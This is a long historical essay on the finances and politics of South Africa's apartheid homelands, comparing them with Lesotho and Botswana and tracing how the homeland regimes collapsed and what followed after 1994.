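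The removals had several causes. White farmers evicted tenants partly because they had bought tractors. At Mogopa, which was feeding itself, the government mostly wanted to clear a Black settlement from an area it had designated white. In *Apartheid and the Bantustans*, Evans (2025) describes the whole policy as "blundering and piecemeal", with officials responding to African protest and to pressure from business. Labour control remained one of their aims and explains why the homelands' workers had contracts and passes, but by then it did little to explain why the government wanted so many other people there.

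The change weakened the homeland governments. Malawi had called its miners home in 1974, but a homeland leader in 1980 could not usefully threaten to do the same. Other men would have taken the jobs within weeks, and the homeland would have lost the wages it depended on.

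## Budgets paid from outside, and the comparison with Lesotho and Botswana

Homeland governments depended on Pretoria for their income as well as for most of their residents' jobs. By Wolpe's figures, Transkei's government had about £18 million to spend in 1971 and raised only £3.5 million of it, or 19 per cent, from its own citizens. Independence five years later made little difference, as Transkei raised only 23 per cent of its revenue itself in 1978/79, according to Deon Geldenhuys's *South Africa's Black Homelands* (1981), a study for the South African Institute of International Affairs.

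The table combines his figures with those of the CIA.

| Homeland | Period | Share of budget from Pretoria |
|---|---|---|
| Transkei | 1978/79 | 77% |
| Transkei | about 1982 | 75% |
| Venda | 1978/79 | 77% |
| Bophuthatswana | 1978/79 | 67% |
| Ciskei | about 1982 | up to 80% |
| Lebowa | 1975–79 | nearly 75% |
| All ten | 1978/79 | 58% |
| All ten | about 1982 | about 67% |

The 58 per cent for all ten homelands looks low beside the other rows. For the independent homelands, Geldenhuys treated the indirect taxes that Pretoria collected and passed on to them as South African money. The total for all ten may count some such payments as the homelands' own revenue.

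### Earned in one place, taxed in another

Suppose a man from Ciskei works in a Johannesburg factory. The taxes on the factory's profits and his wages go to Pretoria, as do the sales tax and any customs duty on the boots or radio he buys in the city. He sends some money home, but his wife may spend it in East London or King William's Town, just outside Ciskei, because the shops are there. Ciskei's government has to provide a school for his children and a clinic for his parents, but it collects almost nothing from what he earns.

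The CIA thought that as much as 80 per cent of Ciskei's wage income was spent outside the territory. Geldenhuys reports that in 1975 residents across all the homelands spent 44 per cent of their purchasing power, or about R584 million, elsewhere.

The homelands had about 35 per cent of the region's people in 1976 but produced only 3.6 per cent of its output. At 1970 prices, output was R68 per resident, while income, including the wages of commuters and migrants, was R187. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of residents' income came from outside the homelands, where their own governments could not tax it. The CIA put the share at about 80 per cent in KaNgwane and 88 per cent in KwaNdebele. Even production inside a homeland could be hard to tax. Lebowa's mines produced minerals worth $75 million in 1979, but companies processed the ore elsewhere and sent their profits to white South Africa.

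Homeland leaders objected to calling Pretoria's grants a subsidy. They said the grants matched the taxes their migrants paid in the white cities, and the CIA agreed. On this view the grants were largely a refund. But these migrants could not vote for the Parliament that decided how much to return, and homeland governments could not collect the money themselves if Parliament returned too little.

### Transkei's accounts for 1991/92

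In 1992 the parties negotiating the end of white rule at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA) asked the four independent homelands for their accounts. The Transkei delegation's *Position Paper to Meeting of Sub-Committee on Monday 2 March 1992* (1992) lists what Pretoria paid the territory in that financial year.

| Payment from Pretoria | R million | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
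| Ordinary transfer | 1,368 | General spending |
| Pensions and social assistance | 264 | Benefits, including increases |
| Salary adjustment | 128 | Pay rises for officials |
| Customs and excise | 502 | Transkei's share of duties |
| Tax compensation | 307 | Other taxes collected in South Africa |
| VAT compensation | 162 | Value added tax |
| Fuel levy | 65 | Tax on fuel |
| Use of the rand | 34 | Circulation of South African money in Transkei |
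| Industrial incentives | 20 | Payments to attract employers |
| Total | about 2,850 | |

Nearly half of the money came as the ordinary transfer, a grant whose size depended on South Africa's budget. Another 38 per cent compensated Transkei for customs, VAT and other taxes or charges. Transkei had a stronger claim to these payments, since they rested on agreements or on taxes its people had already paid, but South Africa still collected the money first.

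The taxes Transkei collected directly were small by comparison. Each dwelling owed R10 a year in local tax and another R10 in general levy. A family with a plot of up to three morgen, about 2.6 hectares, paid R20 a year for it, and a general dealer paid R150 for a trading licence. One old-age pension payment was R470, about what 23 dwellings paid in local tax and levy in a year. Transkei also taxed incomes and companies, but to attract companies it charged them 35 per cent, when South Africa charged about 50. The delegation gave no total for this revenue.

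Loans covered much of the shortfall. Transkei owed R3.31 billion, more than a year's transfers from Pretoria. Bonds and local stock accounted for R1.16 billion of this and bank overdrafts for R1.24 billion, some dating from 1986/87. Most of the rest came from the Development Bank of Southern Africa, which Pretoria had set up with the independent homelands. Foreign lenders had supplied R13 million, or 0.4 per cent of the debt.

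The Transkei government's separate submission, *Administrative, Financial and Practical Effects of Reincorporation of the T.B.V.C. States* (1992), puts the debt at only R2.41 billion. The difference is close to the R892 million that Transkei owed on overdrafts at two commercial banks, so the lower figure may leave the overdrafts out. At the stated rate of 18.75 per cent, a year's interest on them would have cost R167 million, slightly more than Transkei received in VAT compensation.

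### What the money bought, and what it cost

Transkei's administration employed about 19,000 people in 1969. By June 1991 it had 42,456 posts, not counting teachers, and had added more than 4,000 of them in the previous year. The Transkei delegation attributed this increase to the takeover of hospitals and special schools and to changes in the running of police stations and other services. These salaries supported many families and gave the government a large number of people who depended on it. The state also paid pensions and grants to 254,928 people. For an old woman in a village, these payments were probably the most useful thing a homeland government did, so not all of the budget was patronage.

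Much of this money went on patronage, though. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *'If You Won One, Would You Keep It?'* reported that a commission of inquiry into Transkei's finances had found that the Matanzima brothers, who had led the territory since 1963, had cost it at least $35 million through graft and mismanagement. Pretoria had bought businesses from white residents and given them to Transkei, which sold many of them to ministers and their friends for a tenth of their value. In 1985 the government bought 1,884 Austrian tractors. More than 220 disappeared from its records, and many others were sold cheaply to the brothers' associates, who kept the official number plates to get free petrol. The Republic of Transkei, by then under a military government, said that homelands typically built a large jail, a stadium, a casino and palatial offices.

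South Africa's foreign minister estimated that homeland governments misappropriated 5 per cent of the money they received. That would be $70 million a year, based on the $1.4 billion a year that the newspaper said South Africa was spending. The true figure may have been higher, since a minister defending the policy had no reason to exaggerate the losses.

Pretoria tolerated this because it could not easily let a homeland go bankrupt. It had told the world that these were viable countries, and by 1987 it had guaranteed $700 million in loans to rescue their economies. A government that expects a rescue has less reason to stop overspending, a problem economists call a soft budget constraint. Homeland leaders therefore had some bargaining power over how much money they received, but far less over policy. Each rescue also gave Pretoria another reason to inspect their accounts.

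Pretoria paid for the commission that investigated the Matanzimas. When Transkei's parliament met to consider measures against corruption, one member, Victor Mditshwa, said members feared "we could be squeezed financially" if they did nothing. Transkei later signed a structural adjustment agreement with South Africa. The term "structural adjustment" comes from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which lend to governments on condition that they reform their spending. Transkei's treasury also limited spending, which left at least 7,334 government posts unfilled in 1991.

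Pretoria had more direct control through the officials it lent to the homelands. In the early 1980s, according to the CIA, South Africans held key positions in Transkei's ministries and army. By June 1991 Transkei still needed Pretoria's money but had largely replaced its staff, and only 30 South African officers held posts in a civil service of about 35,000 people.

A homeland could not enforce the promises it received in return for cooperating. Before Ciskei's independence, Lennox Sebe held out for more land, South African citizenship for its people and a favourable financial arrangement. He believed Pretoria had agreed, but the CIA reports that it went back on most of these promises. Lebowa's chief minister, Cedric Phatudi, accused Pretoria of giving more money to homelands that were willing to take independence. His accusation is hard to confirm, since Lebowa already got a larger share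 of its budget from Pretoria than most homelands did and received an increase around 1980.

Transkei tried open defiance in 1978. After South Africa made the disputed corridor, East Griqualand, part of Natal, Matanzima carried out his threat to break off diplomatic relations and cancelled the two governments' non-aggression pact. Geldenhuys writes that many observers thought his real aim was to win recognition abroad. The break was always limited, because the two governments soon exchanged trade representatives with full diplomatic immunity. No foreign recognition followed, and in March 1980 Transkei restored both relations and the pact.

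Outside funding does not always leave a government this weak. South Africa's present provinces also raise little of their own revenue, but according to the National Treasury's *Profile of the Provinces*, the constitution entitles them to an equitable share of national revenue, and a yearly Act sets out each province's allocation. Their residents also elect the national Parliament that passes the Act. Homeland governments had no constitutional right to a share of revenue, and their residents did not elect the South African Parliament.

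### Platinum and casinos

Bophuthatswana came closest to funding itself. It had platinum, chromite, vanadium and other minerals, and in 1979 mining produced 55 per cent of the value of its cash economy. Sun City, a casino resort within easy reach of Johannesburg, opened at the end of that year. Before then, Bophuthatswana already raised a third of its own revenue, ten percentage points more than Transkei or Venda. The share may well have risen once it began collecting casino taxes.

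In 1992 the Bophuthatswana government told CODESA that it had brought its finances under control and needed no formal adjustment agreement. It put state debt at R416 million, with repayments and interest taking only 0.5 per cent of current spending. In CODESA Working Group 4's *Report on the Administrative, Financial and Practical Effects of Reincorporation*, eighteen parties favoured returning the four nominally independent homelands to South Africa, while Bophuthatswana preferred to remain independent. It therefore had a motive to present itself as solvent, but Transkei's submission also gives Bophuthatswana the smallest debt of the four.

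Bophuthatswana's income depended heavily on South Africa. South Africans came to Sun City because casinos were banned at home, so Pretoria could have ruined the business by legalising them. Mining provided only a tenth of Bophuthatswana's paid jobs, and commuters to the Pretoria–Johannesburg area earned 45 per cent of its wage income. Pretoria also paid much of the defence budget, and the CIA thought that officers on loan gave the South African military effective control of Bophuthatswana's army. President Lucas Mangope's government had more money than those of other homeland leaders, but he could not rely on his own soldiers if he fell out with Pretoria, and his government collapsed in 1994.

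### Lesotho: recognised and still dependent

Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland might easily have become homelands too. In the 1950s the Tomlinson Commission proposed combining them with South Africa's reserves to form seven ethnic homelands. Britain kept the three territories until independence. Basutoland became Lesotho and Bechuanaland became Botswana in 1966, and Swaziland became independent in 1968.

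Lesotho is the closest match for Transkei, its neighbour. Both had mountainous land, few local jobs and a long history of sending men to the mines. In the early 1980s migrants' earnings made up roughly half of Lesotho's gross national product. Most of the government's revenue came from a customs union with South Africa, which surrounds the country.

That union dated from 1910. South Africa collected the duties and for decades paid the three territories a fixed share, about 1.3 per cent between them. In 1969, now as independent countries, they negotiated a new formula, which in simplified form was:

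payment = 1.42 × (country's dutiable goods ÷ union's dutiable goods) × revenue pool

"Dutiable goods" here means imports plus locally made goods, such as beer, that were subject to excise duty. If a country accounted for 2 per cent of these goods and the pool held R500 million, its basic share would be R10 million, which the multiplier would raise to R14.2 million. The extra 42 per cent compensated South Africa's partners for the effects of its control over tariffs. South Africa set tariffs to protect its own factories, so its partners paid more for imports, attracted less industry and could not choose their own rates. They also had to wait about two years for the full payment.

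Lesotho, Botswana and Swaziland would not admit the homelands to the customs union, because that would have meant recognising them. South Africa therefore signed separate agreements with Transkei and the other independent homelands, which Geldenhuys says gave them equivalent customs benefits. If recognition made a difference to Lesotho, it must have been in something other than customs benefits.

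Recognition brought foreign aid and a hearing abroad. In December 1976, after a dispute over closed border posts between Lesotho and Transkei, the UN Security Council praised Lesotho for refusing to recognise Transkei and appealed for economic help for Lesotho. A recognised government could also make rules about its miners' pay. From 1974 Lesotho required them to have 60 per cent of most of their wages paid into a bank at home, where the deposits became a source of credit for the country. By contrast, the interest on Transkei miners' deferred pay had gone to a fund controlled by the mining industry and South African officials.

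Lesotho also sheltered opponents of apartheid, which no homeland could have done openly for long. South African commandos attacked Maseru, Lesotho's capital, in December 1982 and killed 42 people. The Security Council condemned the raid, but Lesotho had no way to prevent another.

On 1 January 1986 South Africa began holding up almost all traffic at the border, demanding that Lesotho expel members of the ANC. Food and fuel ran short. On 20 January the army, under Major General Justin Lekhanya, overthrew the prime minister, Leabua Jonathan. Less than a month after the blockade began, the new rulers had flown about 60 ANC members out of the country and South Africa had lifted it. Jonathan also had enemies at home. He had cancelled an election in 1970 when he was losing it, and his party's armed youth wing had clashed with the army, so the blockade was probably not the only cause of the coup.

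International recognition made it slower and more embarrassing for South Africa to coerce Lesotho. South Africa could abolish KaNgwane's assembly by decree, but it had to close an international border to put comparable pressure on Lesotho. Lesotho remained a country even after the coup, and in October 1986 it signed a treaty to sell South Africa water from its highlands in return for royalties. But recognition did not give its people the right to work in South Africa, and Lesotho could not have withdrawn its miners, as Malawi had done, without losing much of its national income.

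### Botswana and its diamonds

At independence Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries, and British grants paid for about half of its government's ordinary spending. The diamond company De Beers found a major deposit at Orapa in 1967 and opened a mine there in 1971. In 1975 the government renegotiated its terms with De Beers and raised its share of the mining company from 15 to 50 per cent. Including taxes and royalties, it eventually received around three-quarters of the profits. A second large mine, Jwaneng, opened in 1982, and by the mid-1980s minerals supplied about half of government revenue.

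Botswana stopped needing British budget grants in the early 1970s. It introduced its own currency in 1976, paid for roads, schools and clinics, and built up large foreign reserves. These reserves gave it time to respond if trade or migrants' wages suddenly fell. It also refused to sign a security pact with South Africa, whereas Swaziland secretly agreed to one in 1982.

Diamond revenue made it much harder for Pretoria to exert control over Botswana through its budget, but the country was still vulnerable. It bought most of its imports from or through South Africa, and in June 1985 South African troops raided its capital, Gaborone, killing 12 people. Botswana tried to avoid provoking South Africa, and although it accepted refugees, it did not allow the ANC to keep military bases.

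Like Botswana, Bophuthatswana had Tswana people, valuable minerals and, in 1980, a population of about the same order. Its mineral income let it pay its bills and made its finances healthier than Transkei's, but it was unrecognised, its only official route to the outside world was through Pretoria, and South African officers effectively controlled its army. Botswana could use its revenue to support an independent foreign policy.

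This comparison cannot isolate the effects of money and recognition, because Botswana and Bophuthatswana had been different for almost a century. Butler, Rotberg and Adams (1978) explain in *The Black Homelands of South Africa* that Britain took the largest part of the Tswana lands under its protection in 1885 to block expansion by the Transvaal and Germany. Tswana communities to the south and east came under the Cape and the Transvaal and lost much of their land. In 1897 the Cape opened some of it to white settlers, partly as punishment for a rebellion. Botswana therefore began independence with one very large territory, while Bophuthatswana inherited scattered blocks. Botswana, unlike Lesotho, also had a northern border that South Africa did not control. It had only about a million people to share the diamond income.

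The Swazi were also divided, between the KaNgwane homeland and independent Swaziland. The CIA put annual income in KaNgwane at about $315 a person, roughly half the level in Swaziland. Swaziland had its own sugar, timber and mineral exports and had received British aid, so its recognition as a state may not explain the gap. Recognition also did not guarantee political freedom, since King Sobhuza II suspended the constitution in 1973 and ruled without parties.

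Botswana's first budgets depended heavily on British aid, which is perhaps the hardest case for any argument that outside money necessarily made a government powerless. But Britain did not need Botswana's workers for its own mines, did not want to make British residents citizens of Botswana, and wanted the grants to end.

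## Where control broke down

Several homeland governments refused to obey Pretoria or collapsed when their own people stopped obeying them. These governments had strong reasons to obey, because Pretoria supplied most of their money and many of their army officers. Over the same years, Pretoria made concessions to Black factory workers and township residents, who had no assembly or cabinet.

### KwaZulu and the right to refuse

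Pretoria presented independence as self-determination, so it needed each homeland's government to ask for it. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, KwaZulu's chief minister, never did. By the CIA's figures, more than a quarter of the people Pretoria assigned to homelands were assigned to KwaZulu. If he had accepted independence, the number of people losing South African nationality would have risen from about 8.6 million to 14 million.

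Buthelezi objected that independence would cost Zulus their citizenship and their place in national politics. According to Time's *A Voice for Compromise*, in 1981 he also turned down Pretoria's offer to build his administration's headquarters because he feared being in its debt, and KwaZulu saved $18 million from its own taxes to build them. *Inkatha and KwaZulu*, an account sympathetic to him, describes a long struggle to block apartheid's final stage. He also had personal reasons to refuse independence, since he could hope to become a national leader in South Africa but not as president of some twenty scattered pieces of Natal. Another Zulu leader might have accepted it, as the Mail & Guardian mentions rival parties, supposedly close to the king's uncles, that were said to favour independence.

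Pretoria could tolerate Buthelezi's refusal of independence because he helped it against the ANC. The Conversation's *Mangosuthu Buthelezi* says he cooperated with the government to keep the ANC from power, and that South Africa's army trained some members of Inkatha, the movement he had revived in 1975. The TRC notes that every member of KwaZulu's assembly belonged to Inkatha, and that many of them were chiefs. Thousands of people died in fighting between Inkatha and ANC supporters.

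### Transkei's quarrel of 1978

When Kaiser Matanzima broke off relations with South Africa in April 1978, he also expelled all 27 South African advisers to his army of about 320 men. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *The Homelands from 1960 to 1990*, the army still depended on South Africa for weapons, and its discipline quickly worsened. Senior officers faced accusations of trying to defraud the government of R3 million and of joining an attempted police coup. Matanzima then hired about 35 veterans of Rhodesia's war, led by Ron Reid-Daly, the former commander of a special forces unit called the Selous Scouts. The commission thought Reid-Daly probably had the approval of South Africa's military, so Matanzima may have replaced Pretoria's advisers with other men who were working with Pretoria.

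Matanzima's quarrel with Pretoria did bring Transkei some money. Transkei was negotiating a loan from Nigeria that would have helped pay for a harbour and train its army and police. The deal would also have brought a Nigerian military presence to South Africa's border. In April 1980 Pretoria transferred R118 million to Transkei, and the commission says this payment ended the Nigerian deal. Two years later Transkei's army received R80 million more than its normal budget. The possibility of foreign backing gave Matanzima something to bargain with, but he did not get East Griqualand, the land over which he had broken off relations.

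### The revolt in KwaNdebele

For years the South African government expected Bophuthatswana or Lebowa to absorb the southern Ndebele, and it had not originally meant to create a homeland for them. KwaNdebele became self-governing in 1981, and the next year its assembly asked the cabinet to seek independence. KwaNdebele had few roads and no hospitals, so officials decided to add Moutse, a neighbouring district of about 120,000 people, to make it look more viable.

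Adding Moutse to KwaNdebele contradicted the theory behind the homelands. According to census figures cited by the TRC, 58 per cent of Moutse's people were Sotho and only 38 per cent Ndebele. But redrawing the boundary enlarged KwaNdebele without the expense of buying white farms or the bad publicity of moving people by truck. The government also planned to add Ekangala, a township of nearly 5,000 people, most of whom had come from crowded areas east of Johannesburg to find housing. The magazine *The Black Sash* reported in August 1986 that residents felt tricked because nobody had told them about the plan before they moved in, and that they feared losing their South African citizenship.

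Vigilantes called Imbokodo, who were loyal to KwaNdebele's government, set out to break the opposition. A cabinet minister joined their night raids on Ekangala. Police rescued Peter Kose, a leader of the residents' committee, after his third abduction, but he was then jailed on an assault charge brought by his abductors. By the end of 1985 nearly a third of the township's residents had fled. South African officials in the area objected to giving KwaNdebele control of its own police, but the commission found that the government went ahead.

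On 1 January 1986 Imbokodo attacked two villages in Moutse, and the conflict spread across the homeland. SABC's *Special Report Transcript Episode 31* reports that more than 150 people died and almost every business in the region was destroyed. The people of Moutse fought alongside KwaNdebele's royal family and young supporters of the United Democratic Front (UDF), a national alliance of anti-apartheid groups. The royal family's opposition made it hard for the cabinet to claim that the Ndebele as a people wanted their own state.

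In August the KwaNdebele assembly rejected independence, and crowds celebrated outside. Its members had the same power to refuse as Buthelezi, but it took a revolt to make them use it. They also had to defend the decision, because Pretoria was still trying to force independence on the homeland in 1987, according to Peires (1992) in *The Implosion of Transkei and Ciskei*. The Centre for Applied Legal Studies followed the dispute through the courts, which heard opponents' challenge to the transfer of Moutse and a separate case over women's right to vote.

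### Strikes, townships and sanctions

In the first three months of 1973, up to 100,000 African workers went on strike in and around Durban, although the law gave them almost no right to do so. They often refused to choose leaders, whom employers could have dismissed or the police could have arrested. Many went back to work with small pay rises.

Manufacturing produced almost a quarter of South Africa's output by then, roughly as much as mining and farming combined. It needed large numbers of semi-skilled machine operators, and there were too few white workers to fill the jobs. Employers could still dismiss strikers, and the state could use the pass laws to send them to a homeland, but training replacements took time and stopped production. This gave factory workers bargaining power that unskilled migrants in an overcrowded labour market lacked.

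In 1979 the South African government allowed African unions to register and take part in official wage bargaining, hoping to control them. It at first meant to exclude migrants and commuters from the homelands but soon dropped that restriction, and the unions grew rapidly. In the homelands, Ciskei's government detained and tortured organisers and had banned one of the main unions by 1983, while unions could not operate in Transkei until soldiers took power there, according to the TRC. A worker living in Mdantsane, in Ciskei, could therefore join a union in East London that Ciskei had banned.

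A revolt in the townships began in September 1984 with protests against rent increases and spread across the country. Residents boycotted rents, schools and shops, and attacked Black councillors, whom they saw as agents of the government. The government declared a state of emergency in parts of the country in July 1985. Chase Manhattan, an American bank, then stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, other banks followed, and in September the government froze repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. In 1986 the US Congress imposed trade and investment sanctions over President Reagan's veto, and the South African government repealed the pass laws. The effect of sanctions is hard to measure separately from that of the revolt, because the revolt was a major reason lenders lost confidence.

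### A general changes sides

Transkei's army removed two prime ministers in 1987. In September it forced out George Matanzima, Kaiser's brother, after an inquiry exposed his corruption. His successor, Stella Sigcau, lasted 86 days before General Bantu Holomisa deposed her on 30 December. Peires writes that Holomisa at first seemed to be working for Kaiser Matanzima. The new cabinet was full of Kaiser's supporters, and South African security police killed several suspected ANC guerrillas in Transkei.

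Matanzima and Holomisa fell out over who should be paramount chief of the Thembu. Matanzima had driven the previous paramount, Sabata Dalindyebo, into exile, and now wanted an ally in the post. Holomisa blocked his candidate. Officially this was a tribal matter, so Pretoria could not easily interfere. In October 1989 tens of thousands of people attended Sabata's reburial and openly flew the ANC's flag. Within a week Holomisa's government had released six imprisoned ANC guerrillas. It then announced that it would legalise the ANC, a few months before President F. W. de Klerk did the same for the whole country.

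Pretoria tried to control Holomisa by putting financial pressure on Transkei. It threatened to delay Transkei's customs payments because of a ban on South African sorghum beer, although it had not objected when Matanzima introduced the ban in 1985. It also refused to approve pay rises for Transkei's civil servants, but Holomisa borrowed from the state pension fund and paid the rises anyway.

In November 1990 Craig Duli, a former member of Holomisa's government, crossed from South Africa with about 30 armed men and occupied the top floor of the civil service headquarters in Umtata. Holomisa offered to send troops to protect the South African embassy. When the embassy said it did not need them, he announced this on the radio as proof that he had the situation under control. This left South Africa with no excuse to send its own troops. Thousands of civilians came into the streets asking for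 weapons to defend him. Duli died in the fighting. Peires has no doubt that parts of South Africa's security forces were involved, but could not establish at what level this was approved.

Transkei's officials and traders did not defend the system that paid them, although many scholars had expected them to. Peires argues that they had treated Matanzima as a patron and felt no loyalty to him once he could no longer provide jobs and licences. Holomisa protected their salaries, and by 1990 they could expect the ANC to be running the country soon. Transkei still depended on Pretoria's money, as it had in 1978, but its ruler now had the support of his army and an ally that was likely to win.

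Transkei's formal independence also helped protect Chris Hani, chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing. When Pretoria withdrew its promise not to prosecute him, he moved to Umtata, Transkei's capital, where South African police could not openly arrest him.

### Why Gqozo survived Bisho

In March 1990 Brigadier Oupa Gqozo overthrew Lennox Sebe in Ciskei. He at first appeared on platforms with the ANC, but soon turned against it and came to rely on South African military intelligence. In February 1991 Pretoria took charge of Ciskei's finance, justice and state administration. The government later dismissed more than 3,000 state employees who had gone on strike.

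National ANC leaders had been courting homeland rulers, and by November 1990 three of the four independent homelands had agreed to back them. Laura Evans argues in *The Mass Action Campaign of 1992* (2024) that residents' associations, churches and unions around Ciskei pushed the ANC leaders into confronting its ruler, Gqozo. On 7 September 1992 more than 80,000 people marched on Bisho, Ciskei's capital, to demand that he go.

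The organisers of the Bhisho march hoped that Ciskei's soldiers and civil servants would change sides. Evans (2024), in *The Bhisho March and Massacre of September 1992*, calls this a miscalculation, partly because ANC supporters had often attacked Ciskei's police and soldiers in the months before. Officers on loan from South Africa also dominated the army's command. When some of the march's leaders took a group through a gap in a stadium fence, the soldiers fired more than 425 rounds. They killed 28 marchers and one of their own men, and injured more than 200 people. The TRC, which counted thirty deaths, found the shooting out of all proportion to the threat. It held Gqozo and his army responsible, and the march's leaders partly accountable.

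Historians usually say that the massacre frightened both sides back into negotiations. Evans thinks it interrupted progress they were already making, although fear for the economy then helped bring de Klerk and Nelson Mandela together. Before the end of the month, they signed an agreement to resume talks. Gqozo stayed in power for another eighteen months.

### The strike that brought down Mangope

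Lucas Mangope had also survived open opposition in Bophuthatswana. South African troops put down a coup against him in 1988. In March 1990 his own soldiers fired on a crowd of at least 50,000 people demanding his resignation, killing 11 and injuring 450, according to the TRC.

By early 1994 South Africa's interim constitution was due to abolish Bophuthatswana on 27 April, the day of the election. Mangope insisted that it would stay independent and take no part in the vote. This alarmed his 64,000 public servants, who wanted to know who would pay their salaries and pensions. According to *The Background*, a chapter of the official inquiry into the violence, 71 per cent of Bophuthatswana's income came from South Africa. The share it raised itself was therefore slightly lower than in 1979, despite the casinos. Mangope threatened to dismiss any public servants who belonged to the ANC.

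In late February workers in about 52 departments went on strike, followed by about 30,000 teachers. Nurses and broadcasters joined them. On 10 March some police officers marched to the South African embassy, while others laid down their weapons and joined protesting students. Amnesty International's *South Africa* (1994) reports that officers publicly refused to keep serving as a tool of any political party, including Mangope's.

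Mangope did not trust Pretoria to rescue him again, so he asked the Afrikaner Volksfront, a white right-wing alliance, for help. Members of a more extreme group, the Afrikaner Weerstandsbeweging, came uninvited and shot Black civilians. Bophuthatswana's soldiers threatened to attack the right-wingers, who withdrew. The army's commander then ignored Mangope's orders and called in South African troops. On 12 March a delegation from South Africa told Mangope he was no longer president. Amnesty International estimates that up to 100 people may have died in the events.

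Financial pressure from South Africa helped the strikers. *Findings and Recommendations*, another chapter of the inquiry, says that the multiparty council overseeing the country's transition had pressed a development bank to refuse Bophuthatswana a loan and had withheld the homeland's customs money. This is probably why a public-sector strike succeeded there after one failed in Ciskei, where in 1991 Pretoria still supported Gqozo and enough of his forces obeyed him. By 1994 the authorities in Pretoria wanted Mangope gone, and so did many of his police.

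Three days after Mangope's fall, Lebowa's police went on strike over back pay. Green Left's *Mandela* reports that Ciskei's public servants threatened to follow the example of those in Bophuthatswana. Gqozo's rule in Ciskei ended on 22 March. Buthelezi dropped his boycott of the election at the last moment and took part.

### What homeland policing cost

Homeland leaders used their police mainly against political opponents, and the TRC concluded that these forces were generally above the law. Between 35 and 40 per cent of the serious abuses reported to it took place in homelands. The commission relied on voluntary statements and could not send staff to every rural area, so this range may understate the homelands' share. For 1983 to 1989, the worst period, the TRC found that almost half the perpetrators whom victims identified belonged to a homeland police force.

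KwaZulu had the most reported abuses, almost five times as many as KwaNdebele, which came next. People named Inkatha more often than any other group as responsible for abuses in the homelands. Buthelezi's refusal of independence had protected millions of people from losing their citizenship, but it did not protect KwaZulu's residents from this violence.

Pretoria often disclaimed responsibility for events in the four independent homelands, saying they were foreign countries. In 1987 Ciskei refused visas to a French couple who wanted to visit their son in jail. The Los Angeles Times reported that South Africa at first said it could not help, then intervened when the French government insisted. Yet South Africans had trained, armed and often commanded the homelands' forces, and the TRC describes South Africa's own forces as kingmakers that could overthrow or rescue a homeland's rulers.

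Outside KwaZulu, the number of reported abuses did not depend much on whether a homeland was independent. Independence seems to have affected who took the blame more than how the police behaved.

### Which pressure mattered more?

Peires argues that the collapse of the homelands may have been one of the main reasons for de Klerk's reforms. In his view, it taught Pretoria that "government by remote control is simply not reliable". Pretoria was still pushing homeland independence in 1987, but by August 1991 the National Party had decided to abandon the homelands. Between those dates, Pretoria lost control of Transkei, and six other homeland leaders pulled out of talks with de Klerk at the ANC's request.

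The order of events counts against the stronger version of this argument. Unions won legal recognition in 1979, the debt crisis came in 1985 and the pass laws ended in 1986, all before Holomisa took power. De Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, a month before the coup in Ciskei and two months before the homeland leaders' boycott. Strikes, the township revolt and the loss of foreign credit therefore better explain why the government began to negotiate, although the weakening of the Soviet Union also made the ANC seem less dangerous to it. The failures in the homelands better explain why the government gave up on keeping them in any form.

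Workers could still put pressure on the government during the talks. The TRC cites an estimate that a two-day national strike in August 1992 cost businesses R250 million, a loss that no homeland cabinet could have caused by passing a resolution.

The table compares what people could refuse to give in each case with what they achieved.

| Case | What people could refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KwaZulu | Agreement to independence | No independence, but no control over national policy |
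| Transkei, 1978 | Diplomatic relations and a defence pact | More money, no land |
| KwaNdebele, 1986 | Obedience, then the assembly's agreement | No independence |
| Factories and townships, 1973–86 | Work, rent and foreign credit | Legal unions, and part of the pressure that ended the pass laws |
| Transkei, 1989–90 | The army's and officials' obedience | An ANC ally stayed in power |
| Ciskei, 1991–92 | Work and consent, but not the army's obedience | Gqozo stayed |
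| Bophuthatswana, 1994 | Work, then the police's and army's obedience | Mangope fell |

In most of these cases, holding office gave homeland leaders a public platform and the power to refuse independence, but little else. The larger changes came when the government or employers depended on people who could stop cooperating. Holomisa is the main exception, because he used his office to protect Pretoria's enemies, though he relied on soldiers and civilians willing to defend him. In Ciskei, refusing to work or obey was not enough while the army was still prepared to shoot and Pretoria was prepared to pay it.

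Many of the strikers who put pressure on the South African government came from the homelands. A commuter from Mdantsane or a migrant from Transkei had more influence over that government as a union member in the city than as a voter at home.

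## What outlived the homelands after 1994

Once the pass laws and homeland borders had gone, South Africans could live where they liked, and many left the old reserves. *Invisible Borders* (Courtney 2026) puts the share of the population living in the former homelands at 47 per cent in 1991 and 29.5 per cent now. But the country's population grew by well over half over that period, so the number of people in these areas has probably hardly changed.

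### Better services, few jobs

By 2014, according to Lochmann, electricity and mobile phones had spread through the former homelands, clinics were easier to reach, and hunger had fallen to about the national level. Piped water and brick houses were still scarcer than elsewhere. Poverty also fell, and between 2001 and 2011 some of the largest reductions were in the poorest areas.

In 2014 only about 25 per cent of people in the former homelands had work, around half the rate in the rest of the country and more than 20 percentage points below the rate in formal urban areas. In the 2011 census, the share of people with work ranged from 9 per cent in Msinga, in KwaZulu-Natal, to 60 per cent in Witzenberg, in the Western Cape. Employment rates in the former homelands showed no systematic improvement during the 2000s, although the economy grew by about 4 per cent a year for most of that decade.

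Lochmann's breakdown of household income in 2014 shows how people got by. Smaller sources make up the rest.

| Source of income | Former homelands | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| State grants | 41% | 13% |
| Wages and salaries | 31% | 66% |
| Money from relatives elsewhere | 16% | 6% |
| Business | 6% | 8% |

Wolpe described villages that fed workers' families so that employers could pay less, but by 2014 the villages were themselves supported by taxpayers, through grants, and by relatives in the cities. Unlike the money Pretoria sent to homeland governments, the grants go directly to people who have a legal right to them and can vote for the Parliament that sets the amount.

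### Would the same people find work elsewhere?

Low employment in the former homelands could mean that residents lack the skills employers want, or that too few employers are nearby. Lochmann tried to separate these explanations by following people who lived in a former homeland in 2008 and had no job. Seven years after moving out, nearly 60 per cent of those who left were working, about the same as the average outside the homelands. They were almost three times as likely to have a job as those who stayed. The migrants who found work earned no more than people who found it at home, so they gained mainly from having a job.

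Lochmann compares each person's situation with their own at an earlier date, which removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as upbringing. The comparison can still be biased, because some people move only after a cousin has found them a job, and some who fail in the city go home and drop out of the migrant group. Lochmann got the same result when he repeated the analysis with everyone who had been unemployed in a former homeland at any point in the survey, but this wider sample has the same weakness.

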